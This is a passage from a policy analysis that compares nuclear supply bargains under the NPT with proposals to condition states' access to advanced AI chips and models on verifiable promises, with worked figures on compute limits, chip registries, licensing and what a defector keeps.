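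Inspectors can also miss material at declared sites. Sokolski wrote in 2010 that at roughly two-thirds of the sites the IAEA inspected, it could not ensure continuous checks on reactor fuel that a country could process into bomb material.

The evidence on sanctions is more direct. Between 1945 and 2000, countries pursuing nuclear weapons faced US sanctions in 29 per cent of years if they had a reactor finished or under construction, and in 8.9 per cent if they did not. Miller concedes that unilateral US sanctions have seldom made a country abandon a weapons programme already under way. He thinks they can slow a programme down, and that the prospect of sanctions can deter a government from starting one.

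### The selection problem

All these comparisons are difficult because governments choose whether to ask for nuclear help and whether to join the NPT, and suppliers choose whom to assist. If those choices reflect a country's interest in weapons, the groups that researchers compare differed from the start.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the result. Imagine 100 countries, of which 20 want nuclear weapons. Half of those 20 start a weapons programme whatever anyone else does, and none of the other 80 do. Neither assistance nor the treaty has any effect. Suppose, however, that countries wanting weapons are keener to obtain assistance and more reluctant to join the treaty:

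| Group | Countries | Countries that want weapons | Weapons programmes started | Share starting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received assistance | 40 | 16 | 8 | 20% |
| Received none | 60 | 4 | 2 | 3.3% |
| Joined the treaty | 80 | 4 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Stayed outside | 20 | 16 | 8 | 40% |

Of the 20 countries that wanted weapons, half in every group started a programme, so neither assistance nor the treaty made a difference. To a researcher who could not identify those countries, assistance would falsely appear to make a weapons programme six times as likely, and the treaty to prevent almost all programmes.

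Researchers cannot observe a government's secret aims, so they adjust for signs of them, such as military disputes, rivalries and alliances. Sweden shows why these signs may not be enough. One explicit aim of the nuclear energy programme it created in the late 1940s was to prepare for a weapons programme. A count of reactors or agreements would include Sweden's programme but not its purpose.

Suppliers also choose whom to help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found that they mostly share civilian technology for strategic reasons, favouring allies, their enemies' enemies and fellow democracies. He found little support for the idea that they reward countries for good conduct on non-proliferation. Kroenig's study of suppliers, also titled *Exporting the Bomb*, likewise found that a supplier's strategic position most influenced whether it gave sensitive assistance. These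 choices can distort the apparent effect of assistance. An enemy's enemy is often in a dangerous region and has its own reasons to want a bomb, which would make assistance look more dangerous than it is. An ally under American protection may feel less need for one, which would hide some of the danger.

Governments already inclined to forgo nuclear weapons are more likely to join the NPT. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) adjusts for this and still finds that members were less likely to pursue weapons. If the adjustment captures governments' real intentions, the finding is evidence that the treaty as a whole discouraged members from pursuing weapons. It cannot separate the effect of access under Article IV from the effects of the weapons ban, the inspections, or the reassurance that a neighbour had made the same promise.

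### Why the studies can disagree

The studies appear to contradict each other, but they measured different things:

| Study | What the researchers counted as access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements of all kinds | More weapons programmes and more bombs |
| Kroenig | Weapon designs, weapons-grade material and fuel-making facilities | More bombs |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA help with the fuel cycle | More weapons activity |
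| Miller | Power reactors finished or under construction | No clear difference once industry and wealth are taken into account |

Miller lists seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons without a nuclear energy programme. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) signed an agreement on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor, according to Fuhrmann's data. Any of the five that signed before pursuing weapons are evidence in Fuhrmann's comparison that assistance is dangerous, but in Miller's they raise the rate of weapons programmes among countries without power reactors. Both counts can be correct, because an agreement may bring training and a research reactor long before construction of a power station begins.

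Fuhrmann and Miller still disagree about nuclear energy agreements. When Fuhrmann separated agreements by type, he found that those on nuclear energy were also linked to weapons programmes. Miller replies that many of these agreements never led to an energy programme. Neither result shows which part of an agreement caused harm, if any did.

Miller also did not adjust for cooperation agreements, sensitive transfers or NPT membership in his main models. If reactors encourage weapons by giving a country an excuse to import fuel-making equipment, holding those imports constant would hide that effect. Leaving out these adjustments made it easier to find a dangerous effect of reactors, but he still found no clear one.

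### Cases in which access gave suppliers leverage

To find out whether a government held back because it feared losing access, one has to look at individual decisions. Miller examined four countries, all friends or allies of the United States:

| Country | What it risked losing | Other reasons for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Imported uranium and its plans to reuse spent fuel | US protection, public opposition to nuclear weapons, the norms of the NPT |
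| Sweden | US heavy water and, later, enriched uranium | Several, though Miller rates dependence on US technology as significant |
| Taiwan | US fuel for its power stations | US threats to withdraw military protection and aid |
| South Korea | US equipment and fuel, and Canadian reactors | US threats to withdraw military protection and aid |

Taiwan has the clearest record of why a government would accept restraint in exchange for access. Most of the officials at a 1977 meeting favoured accepting American demands, because nuclear plants would soon generate half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. After the 1973 oil crisis, South Korea was also counting on nuclear power, to reduce its need for imported oil, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors unless it gave up a reprocessing plant. Both governments ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

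Sweden came to depend on the United States almost by accident. It had planned to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of generating electricity, using reactors that contained American heavy water, although military use would have violated the spirit of its cooperation agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors using ordinary water and enriched uranium made more financial sense, but the fuel would have to come from the United States and would bring American inspections. The United States kept the price of enriched uranium low in this period to encourage countries to choose such reactors.

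Miller acknowledges that these cases favour his argument. An ally that relies on American troops risks its security as well as its electricity, and the threat to its security alone may have been enough to change its policy. The officials in Taiwan did discuss fuel, however, so access was at least one consideration.

Four other countries depended on foreign supply for their energy programmes but still obtained weapons, because sanctions gave them too little reason to stop. France faced no threat of US sanctions because it built its bomb before China's 1964 test led the United States to adopt a stricter policy. South African leaders expected no reward for ending their weapons work because they believed sanctions would continue over apartheid. India and Pakistan did face sanctions in the late 1970s, but the United States waived them when it had other strategic priorities.

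### General bargains, side deals and exclusion

Countries also differ in how much they give up by renouncing weapons. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, used a formal model to explain how a powerful state would deal with these differences. In the model, the state offers a general bargain to countries that give up little by complying, makes side deals on better terms with countries that give up more, and excludes those that would require too much in return.

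As a simplified example, suppose a supplier values each country's restraint at 10 units. Ten countries will comply if the supplier gives up 2 units per country to provide benefits, four require 7, and one requires 15.

| Supplier's policy | Countries that comply | Value of their restraint | Cost of benefits | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 2 to everyone | 10 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Offer 7 to everyone | 14 | 140 | 98 | 42 |
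| Offer 2 to everyone, with side deals that bring the total to 7 for four countries | 14 | 140 | 48 | 92 |

The combination is best for the supplier. A more generous general offer would attract the same 14 countries but would give ten of them far more than they need. Satisfying the last country would take more than its restraint is worth, so the supplier leaves it out.

The arrangement fails if the ten countries with the least generous terms learn about the side deals and demand the same. The cost then rises to 98, and the supplier would have done better to make no side deals. The equal-terms clause in the UAE's agreement creates this kind of pressure. The supplier also has to know the least each country would accept, which governments have an incentive to exaggerate.

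Nuclear history only partly fits the model. The NPT resembles the general bargain, and agreements that add benefits or conditions for particular countries resemble the side deals. India's exemption is harder to classify because India received nuclear trade without giving up its weapons. The model explains why a supplier might offer more in return for restraint, but the United States had strategic and commercial reasons to accept less restraint from India.

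### Paying countries not to make nuclear fuel

*Atomic Inducements* (Volpe, 2017) proposed side deals of this kind for American allies and partners that wanted to keep the option of enrichment or reprocessing. The usual alternatives, withholding technology and imposing sanctions, had become less effective. Countries refused American technology could turn to France, Russia and eventually China, and sanctions on an ally would damage a relationship that Washington valued. Taiwan and the UAE had agreed to give up fuel-making, but the United States struggled to persuade Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea or Saudi Arabia to do the same.

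Volpe's answer was to "buy out" the ability to make fuel with a large package of political, economic and military assistance. Timing mattered most, because a country that has built nothing gives up only a plan, and the same promise is harder to secure once the country has laboratories, trained staff and an industry that depends on them. He expected inducements to have little effect on the mature programmes of Japan and South Korea, but thought they might work for Saudi Arabia and Jordan.

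Taiwan and South Korea in the 1970s seem to conflict with this, since suppliers had leverage there because nuclear programmes were already under way. But both countries needed power stations that ran on imported fuel, so each year of operation left them more dependent on the supplier, whereas a country that builds an enrichment plant becomes less dependent. A supplier therefore gains most by offering early terms that lead a country towards power stations that run on imported fuel.

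Rewarding countries early carries what Volpe recognised as a high risk of moral hazard, because the reward may encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. If the United States rewards one country for dropping its enrichment plans, another has a reason to announce some. In the calculation above, a country that would have complied for 2 units could receive 7 by appearing to belong to the more demanding group. An early offer makes such a bluff harder to detect, because the supplier has no construction site or equipment orders to show whether the plan is serious. Volpe also expected non-aligned countries to strongly resist any legally binding promise to give up fuel-making.

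Saudi Arabia has not fulfilled his hopes so far, since it reached its 2026 agreement with Washington without renouncing enrichment. An earlier, larger offer might have succeeded.

### What a designer can infer

The evidence is clearest about which goods were dangerous. India, Pakistan and South Africa all used their energy programmes to justify building enrichment or reprocessing plants that later served their weapons. Power reactors that ran on imported fuel were safer to share because they were visible and their owners had to keep buying fuel from a small group of suppliers. Training and research reactors are harder to judge, because Fuhrmann's broad results suggest some danger but Miller did not test them separately.

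For an AI bargain, whether a good leaves a country dependent or makes it self-sufficient is a more useful test than whether it is labelled "civilian". A supplier would need to ask what the recipient could still do if deliveries stopped, and whether anyone would notice if the recipient broke its promise.

It is hard to tell how much restraint the nuclear bargain produced. Miller counts 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued weapons, but by Way's definitions only four of them (Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia) ever seriously considered building a bomb. Some of the other 24 may have dismissed the idea because they valued nuclear trade, as Japan's nuclear industry did when it opposed even discussing weapons after North Korea's test in 2006. Many may have had no interest in weapons, in which case access to nuclear technology cannot be credited with stopping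 them.

Access contributed to restraint in Taiwan, South Korea and Sweden, where the threat or prospect of losing supplies affected choices about weapons, but none of the studies supports estimating how much as a percentage. The American alliance was also at stake in Taiwan and South Korea, so a supplier of AI chips that offered no military protection should expect less influence than the United States had there, and less still as other suppliers appear. All five major reactor-exporting countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but American influence over buyers has still declined as the country's share of the nuclear market has fallen.

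## Defining what a state promises and who checks it

A supplier of AI chips must use whatever influence it has over a buyer to obtain a specific promise. The NPT forbids a recognisable object, the nuclear explosive, but governments have not agreed on any AI system to forbid in the same way. An AI bargain therefore has to prohibit either a step towards building a system, such as passing on chips or training a very large model, or a particular use, such as using a model against a country's own citizens.

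For a promise to be workable, outsiders must be able to detect a breach and recognise it as one. The promise should also not restrict most legitimate work. Five promises are plausible candidates, each with a different weakness.

### No diversion to barred users

The narrowest promise is to keep chips away from anyone the supplier has barred. Reselling chips, smuggling them or renting computing power to a barred customer would break it. Nuclear suppliers ask for a similar promise when they require a buyer to get consent before passing on material.

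Good records would expose many breaches. Belfield proposes a registry of advanced chips that logs every change of owner, and thinks it could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible, so each company would have a reason to check its customers.

Belfield expects random audits to be enough, because training a large model takes many chips. Suppose a country has 10,000 registered chips and has diverted 400. An inspector who tries to locate 75 of the registered chips, chosen at random, has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the country has diverted only 16, the chance falls to about 11 per cent.

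Rented computing is harder to police than exported chips because no chip moves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls rely on the ability to detect diversion through third countries and cloud use by barred customers, but do not provide it. Strict rules would also burden honest resellers, as well as universities and cloud companies with users from many countries.

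The promise also leaves the recipient government free. If it kept every chip at home, it could train any model it liked.

### No training above a compute limit

A limit on training would restrain the recipient itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction, has since worked out such a limit in more detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these rules:

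| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval in advance, and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

They also prohibit further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations. A breach therefore means exceeding a number, which is easier to define than "dangerous AI". Developers would report a training run in the middle band before starting it, hand over the training code and let inspectors see the data under supervision.

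The main difficulty is detecting undeclared training runs. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training above a threshold. According to Ansari, both relied on figures supplied by developers, and no jurisdiction has an independent way to verify them. A developer can also train a large "teacher" model in private, use its answers to train a smaller model below the limit, and release only the smaller one.

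A limit this low would restrict much ordinary work. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about twenty times the permitted maximum, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues say they chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Belfield uses a threshold a hundred times higher, 10²⁶ operations, and would subject training above it to scrutiny instead of a ban. His version would affect only a few of the largest companies, but it would permit the training that MIRI most wants to stop.

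### Safety regulation at home

A state could instead promise to regulate its own AI developers to an agreed standard. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) makes this its first commitment. Members would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities before deployment and monitor the largest cloud computing customers to find out who was building such models. Each country would continue to set its own rules for models without dangerous abilities.

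The burden on legitimate developers is therefore modest, but it is unclear what counts as a breach. A country with no law would clearly qualify, but other governments might disagree about whether a country with a good law and a regulator reluctant to enforce it should lose its chips. O'Keefe admits that the content of the standards has not been settled. He also expects governments to be tempted to regulate their national champions leniently, and thinks regulating a government's own AI projects may be harder than regulating private ones.

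Some failures would be visible from published material. Belfield suggests comparing what companies have promised in their safety policies with what independent testers find. For example, if a policy requires a certain level of cybersecurity for a given kind of model, an auditor can check whether the company has reached it.

### Protection of model weights

Protecting model weights would stop a thief from obtaining a model without the chips used to train it, but it is difficult to decide what counts as a breach. If theft counted, a state could lose its supply of chips for being the victim of a crime. Defining a breach as a failure to meet a security standard would allow an auditor to find it before anything was stolen.

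The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels that could serve as the standard. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the highest levels are meant to withstand attacks by states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, so a strict standard would have put the suppliers' own companies in breach at that time.

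The promise also has to address developers who deliberately publish their weights so that others can study, adapt and run the models. Publication gives barred users the same access as everyone else, and nobody can recall the copies. A ban on publishing would prevent this, but it would harm the researchers and small companies that depend on open models. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using weights that are already public, and try only to prevent large modifications.

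### No military or repressive use

The wording closest to the nuclear original would concern how a state uses AI. The IAEA has a rule against assisting "any military purpose". Belfield adapts it for an AI agency by replacing the military purpose with development or deployment "in an unsafe or insecure manner".

His change avoids serious problems with a broad ban. A model that summarises hospital records can also summarise informers' reports, and one that plans a supermarket's deliveries can plan an army's. To detect a breach, an inspector would have to know who was using a model and often what they had asked it, which would expose every other user's private affairs. A broad ban would also cover ordinary policing and national defence, including uses that supplier governments would not give up themselves.

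Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that proposals for controlling military AI tend to focus on specific capabilities that rivals want to limit and can verify. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how its proposed agreement could be reached gradually, starting with a narrow promise in which the United States and China jointly declare that they will not use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such a declaration can influence behaviour, but it would be a weak basis for deciding who receives chips.

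### How the main proposals combine the promises

None of the main proposals relies on a single promise. They differ mostly in whether they prohibit large-scale training or regulate it:

| Promise | O'Keefe | Belfield | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversion | Joint export controls against non-members | Chip registry and audits | An agency approves and tracks chip transfers |
| Training limit | No fixed ceiling | Extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ operations | Prohibition above 10²⁴ operations |
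| Domestic regulation | Common safety standards | Standards set by an international agency | National laws that enforce the prohibitions |
| Protection of weights | Cybersecurity requirements | Security that rises with a model's abilities | Security standards at monitored data centres |

O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes the arrangement closest to the original peaceful-use bargain. Members would regulate AI at home, share its benefits, especially with poorer members, and work together to keep high-risk systems from non-members. He treats the sharing as compensation for the burdens of the other two commitments. Because many developing countries think the IAEA's programmes fell short of their promises, he wants likely recipients to help design the benefits from the start. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut off its access to advanced AI hardware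 and software.

The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of O'Keefe's group. He leaves open whether China could join, but warns that if it were excluded, an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the arrangement.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on Article III of the NPT, sets the simpler condition that an international AI agency must have found the importing state compliant with the agency's safeguards. A state that later came into compliance could regain access. Belfield expects the threat of losing access to be effective because new chips soon outperform old ones, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long.

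The agreement would cover very few products. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips. However, he only outlines the recipient's duties. The agency would write most of its safeguards later, as the IAEA did, so early members would join without knowing the full extent of their obligations.

MIRI's proposal is stricter and exists in more than one version. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, prohibits "artificial superintelligence", which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that, so the draft adds a legal presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in violation of the training limits is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors can then look for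 a measurable violation instead of superintelligence itself.

Under the same draft, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Chip sales between members have a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members have a presumption of denial. The rules are stricter for chipmaking machines, and even a member must satisfy the agency that it is unlikely to divert them or leave the treaty. Members could respond to a serious breach, by a member or an outsider, with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force.

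Members could keep using existing AI models and apply for exemptions in fields such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. They would give up developing more capable general-purpose models, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. A government that does not share their estimate of the danger would consider this a very large sacrifice, so the proposal is better understood as a prohibition that permits some peaceful use than as an offer to attract reluctant states.

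In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick instead expect several overlapping institutions with different members to govern AI, with no single body in charge. The institutions' functions would include collective security and wider access for low- and middle-income countries. This arrangement is realistic about how governments behave, but it complicates conditional access. If one institution distributes computing power and another monitors dangerous development, a breach reported to the second affects supply only if the two have agreed in advance that it will. The NPT linked breaches to supply within one treaty.

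### Whether chips are too general-purpose for the comparison

Critics argue that all these proposals start from a bad analogy. As Hatz summarises their case, nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that software is hard to detect, private companies dominate AI development, AI changes quickly and governments disagree about its risks.

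Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She concludes that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not closely alike. It provides concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed approaches, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case in depth, so her selection probably favours authors who find the analogy worthwhile.

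Hatz's reply is a persuasive defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives less support to the chip proposals because they copy the NPT's central exchange rather than just draw lessons from the treaty. She notes that transferring a policy directly requires closer similarity than the other uses of the analogy do.

O'Keefe concedes that AI models, and therefore AI chips, have far more beneficial and harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A nuclear supplier can refuse to export highly enriched uranium and still help a country generate electricity, but an AI supplier cannot separate permitted from prohibited uses as cleanly, because the same chip can be used in a hospital or in a prohibited training run.

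Belfield answers with a narrower comparison, likening training a model to enriching uranium, and would leave ordinary chips unrestricted. This would exempt phones, laptops and most servers, but it would not separate harmful from harmless work inside a large data centre. To tell them apart, a supplier would need to know how the owner was using the chips.

Disagreement about risk may be the greater obstacle. Belfield expects tests of new models to produce evidence that governments can accept. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint. Test results could help them see one, but governments that agree on what a model can do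 may still disagree about whether to stop building it.

### What a countable safeguard looks like

Nuclear inspectors can measure a physical quantity closely tied to the danger, and AI inspectors do not yet have an equivalent. The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms.

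A plant operator declares how much material it holds, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements. The basic calculation is:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 10, ships 15 and has 34 at the end, 1 kilogram is unaccounted for. That may be a measurement error, but a gap approaching 8 kilograms, a "significant quantity", would be alarming. The method is weaker at large plants, because an error of 1 per cent at a plant that handles 800 kilograms a year already amounts to 8 kilograms.

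The eight-kilogram figure is a guide for inspectors and does not permit a state to divert less. The legal prohibition is on nuclear explosives, and the figure helps the agency notice when a state might be making one.

Scher and colleagues propose a comparable declaration for chips. Within 120 days, each member would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, and their serial numbers where available. Members would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

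The number 16 is based on how long chips would take to perform the prohibited total of 10²⁴ operations. At half its rated 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so one chip would need about 11,700 days. Sixteen would need two years, which the paper treats as impractical for a cheat, but 390 would need only a month and 11,700 a single day. The number of chips needed for a forbidden model therefore depends on how long they run, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb however long a state has had it.

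A cluster large enough for a prohibited run may also be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A cluster of 390 chips, which could complete a prohibited run in a month, falls within the uncertain range.

Even an accurate count of chips would not show how they had been used. If all of a plant's plutonium is in place, nobody has made it into a bomb, but a data centre's chips could all be in place and still have been used for forbidden training the previous month. An inspector also needs a truthful account of what the chips did. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk by Scher, acknowledges how hard it is to distinguish benign from dangerous AI.

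A fixed limit on chips also gives less protection over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. To give the same protection, a threshold of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, when inspectors would be looking for single chips. MIRI would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, a measure it calls regrettable, which would prohibit much work now considered normal science.

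### Who should do the checking

Proposals for an international agency differ over what it would inspect. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres, as the IAEA monitors nuclear plants. Trager and colleagues, whose plan he discusses, would have an agency certify whole jurisdictions, as aviation regulators do. Certification suits a state's promise to regulate at home, because the evidence that it has kept the promise is mostly in its laws and the conduct of its officials. Checking a limit on training requires access to individual data centres.

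Recipients would probably trust an agency more than a supplier, particularly if they had votes in it, but the agency's decisions would depend on who controlled it. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a 15-member council could order an inspection of a suspected site by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold a seat, and elected countries would hold the other ten. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council initially consists of the United States and China. According to MIRI, the council must approve inspections unanimously, so either country could block one on its own territory. To compensate, the agreement has both countries use their intelligence services to watch each other.

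An agency would also be slow to build. The IAEA's model agreement for comprehensive inspections came thirteen years after its founding. Companies might also resist, to protect their trade secrets. American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for that reason in the 1990s.

The supplier's own government could begin checking sooner. It already issues export licences, has intelligence services and can stop deliveries without asking an international council. The US diffusion framework took this approach and set security conditions for approved data-centre operators. But a supplier government also has companies to promote and allies to reward. India's nuclear exemption and the different terms for the UAE and Saudi Arabia show how far such interests can change the conditions of access. If the supplier cut off a recipient that had met every requirement,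 the recipient would have no independent finding of compliance to cite.

Private auditors have technical staff and experience handling confidential information. Cloud companies already hold much of what an auditor would want, since their billing records show which chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates using these records as possible now, but each company sees only its own customers, so someone who splits a job among several providers may escape notice. An auditor paid by the company it inspects also has a reason to be lenient. Hatz describes proposals to reduce these risks by letting private firms audit security and management under public oversight, while public bodies test the models that could be most dangerous.

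These checkers can work together, as the IAEA and supplier governments do in nuclear trade. Private auditors could examine the security of data centres, an agency could verify declarations about chips and training, and supplier governments could issue the licences. O'Keefe would add reviews by other member states, which the IAEA also uses.

Such a division would improve the evidence without limiting the supplier's discretion. To limit that discretion, the agreement would have to say that a favourable finding normally entitles a state to buy. MIRI's drafts come closest, because they presume approval, so anyone who wanted to refuse a sale of chips to a member would have to justify it.

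## Choosing what to offer and how it can be withdrawn

Finding a breach gives a supplier little power unless it can then stop supplying, and how easily it can stop depends on what it has supplied. A country that uses a model on an American company's servers can lose access within hours, but it keeps any chips it has already received.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides what AI-producing countries could share into three groups: the resources used to build AI, such as computing power and technical staff; access to finished models; and money from company profits or taxes. The second group includes both published weights and models hosted online. A supplier that may need to withdraw access has to treat these separately, because it can shut down a hosted model but cannot recall published weights.

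### Four offers compared

| Offer | What the recipient gains | What the supplier can see | How fast the supplier can end it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to the country | Freedom to train and run any model, with its data at home | Who bought how many chips, but little about their use without inspections | New deliveries stop at once, but ordinary chips already installed go on working | The chips, and every model trained on them |
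| Computing rented from abroad | Much the same work, without building a data centre | The customer, the number of chips and the hours | Within hours or days | Any model it has trained and downloaded |
| Use of a model on its developer's servers | The abilities of a leading model, without owning chips | The account, and usually the requests | Within hours | Past answers, and software that now lacks a model |
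| A copy of the weights | A finished model to run and adapt in private | Nothing after delivery | Never, although updates can stop | The model itself |

Recipients and suppliers would rank these offers in almost opposite order, because any arrangement that lets a supplier watch for misuse also exposes the recipient's affairs to a foreign company. A ministry might accept that exposure for crop advice but not for defence planning.

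The risk of renting out computing power depends on what the customer does with it. A customer that trains a model and downloads the weights ends up with much the same thing as one that received weights directly, while one that only runs somebody else's model keeps very little. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes "dedicated inference capacity" (computing power reserved for running models), subsidised use of advanced models, help in tailoring them to local needs, the building of domestic expertise, and cash. He would let recipients choose because their needs differ.

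A developer that hosts its own model also loses some control if customers may fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undid the safety training of a model that OpenAI kept on its own servers. A supplier that offers fine-tuning therefore has to check customers' training examples as well as their prompts.

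Many countries would have to rent computing power from abroad or go without it. Gomes cites a count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud companies' data centres, and only 30 of those countries had graphics processors for AI.

### What a defector keeps

O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing could destabilise an agreement. A state could accept computing power and model weights, leave the agreement, and use them to undermine the restraint they were meant to secure. He wants benefits that strengthen the recipient but do little damage if it defects, and thinks his whole plan may depend on finding such benefits.

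A contract could require the state to return its chips, as US nuclear agreements do for supplied reactors and material in some circumstances. But a government that has just broken one promise may well refuse to return the chips.

Belfield argues that stockpiled chips soon go out of date, and his projections allow a rough test of this. He thinks the largest training runs could grow from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 to 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030, a 10,000-fold increase, or about 3.7-fold a year.

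Suppose a country's chips can just match the world's largest training run when deliveries stop, and that it never obtains another chip. Its methods still improve, because researchers elsewhere publish theirs. The estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, gives the last column:

| Years since the last delivery | Largest training run elsewhere (start = 1) | Share of that run the old chips could do in the same time | What the old chips can achieve, in computation at the starting methods (start = 1) |
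|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 27% | 3 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 7% | 9 |
| 3 | 51.8 | 2% | 27 |

Belfield is right that a stockpile cannot keep a country at the frontier. After two years, the country could complete only 7 per cent of a leading training run in the time its rivals took to finish one. That is a serious disadvantage for a government that wants its companies to compete with American ones.

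The last column, however, supports O'Keefe's warning. After two years, the same chips could train a model that would have needed nine times as many chips at the start. If the agreement is meant to prevent a particular danger, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, cutting off deliveries only delays that danger. The defector gets closer to building such a model every year, even as it falls further behind the leaders.

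The chips also age more slowly than the table suggests. Gomes cites a Stanford University estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30 per cent a year, so the same money buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year. The rest of the 3.7-fold growth, a factor of about 2.6, would have to come from developers spending more or training for longer. A country without new deliveries would therefore fall behind mainly because it could not add chips. If developers elsewhere stopped increasing their spending and the largest runs grew only 1.4-fold a year, the old chips could still do about half of a leading run after two years. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if larger training runs stopped producing better models.

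### Chips that need a renewed licence

A supplier could keep some control over chips it has delivered. Belfield describes a small extra processor on each chip that would need a regularly renewed certificate from another party. Without the certificate, the chip would slow down or stop. He also suggests limiting how fast chips exchange data, which would make them hard to combine for a large training run while leaving them useful for smaller jobs.

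Gomes favours licences that a chip can check without an internet connection, so that military and other isolated sites could use them. Under his rules, a chip that missed a scheduled check would lose some abilities but not shut down immediately. He concedes that most older chips would remain outside the system for years.

Similar technology could let a developer place a model in another country without handing over a readable copy. The model would run inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's owner. According to Gomes, most such systems run on ordinary processors. In tests he cites, graphics processors were on average 12 times as fast, so enclaves suit small models better than the most advanced ones.

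The length of a licence determines how the two sides share the risk. With a 90-day licence, the recipient knows after each renewal that its chips will work for another 90 days, but the supplier may have to wait that long to stop them. A cluster of 390 Nvidia H100s needs about a month for a training run that MIRI's proposed treaty would prohibit, so a state that broke its promise just after a renewal could complete about three such runs before the licence expired. A one-day licence would prevent this, but the supplier could then disable a hospital's computers within a day over a diplomatic dispute.

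Recipients therefore cannot rely on a benefit that the supplier can easily withdraw. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries that plan around a promised benefit and then lose it could be more vulnerable than if nobody had offered it. They add that a supplier can deepen this dependence by requiring recipients to use only its cloud services or forbidding them to develop competing models. They expect that commitments to provide benefits will need some way of holding suppliers to them.

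### Tarapur: a thirty-year promise of fuel

India accepted a similar exclusive arrangement for its nuclear power station at Tarapur, which has two American-built reactors. Its foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, described the terms to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). Under a 1963 agreement, the United States would supply enriched uranium for 30 years. India would use only American enriched uranium in the station until 1993 and accept safeguards on it. The IAEA took over the inspections in 1971.

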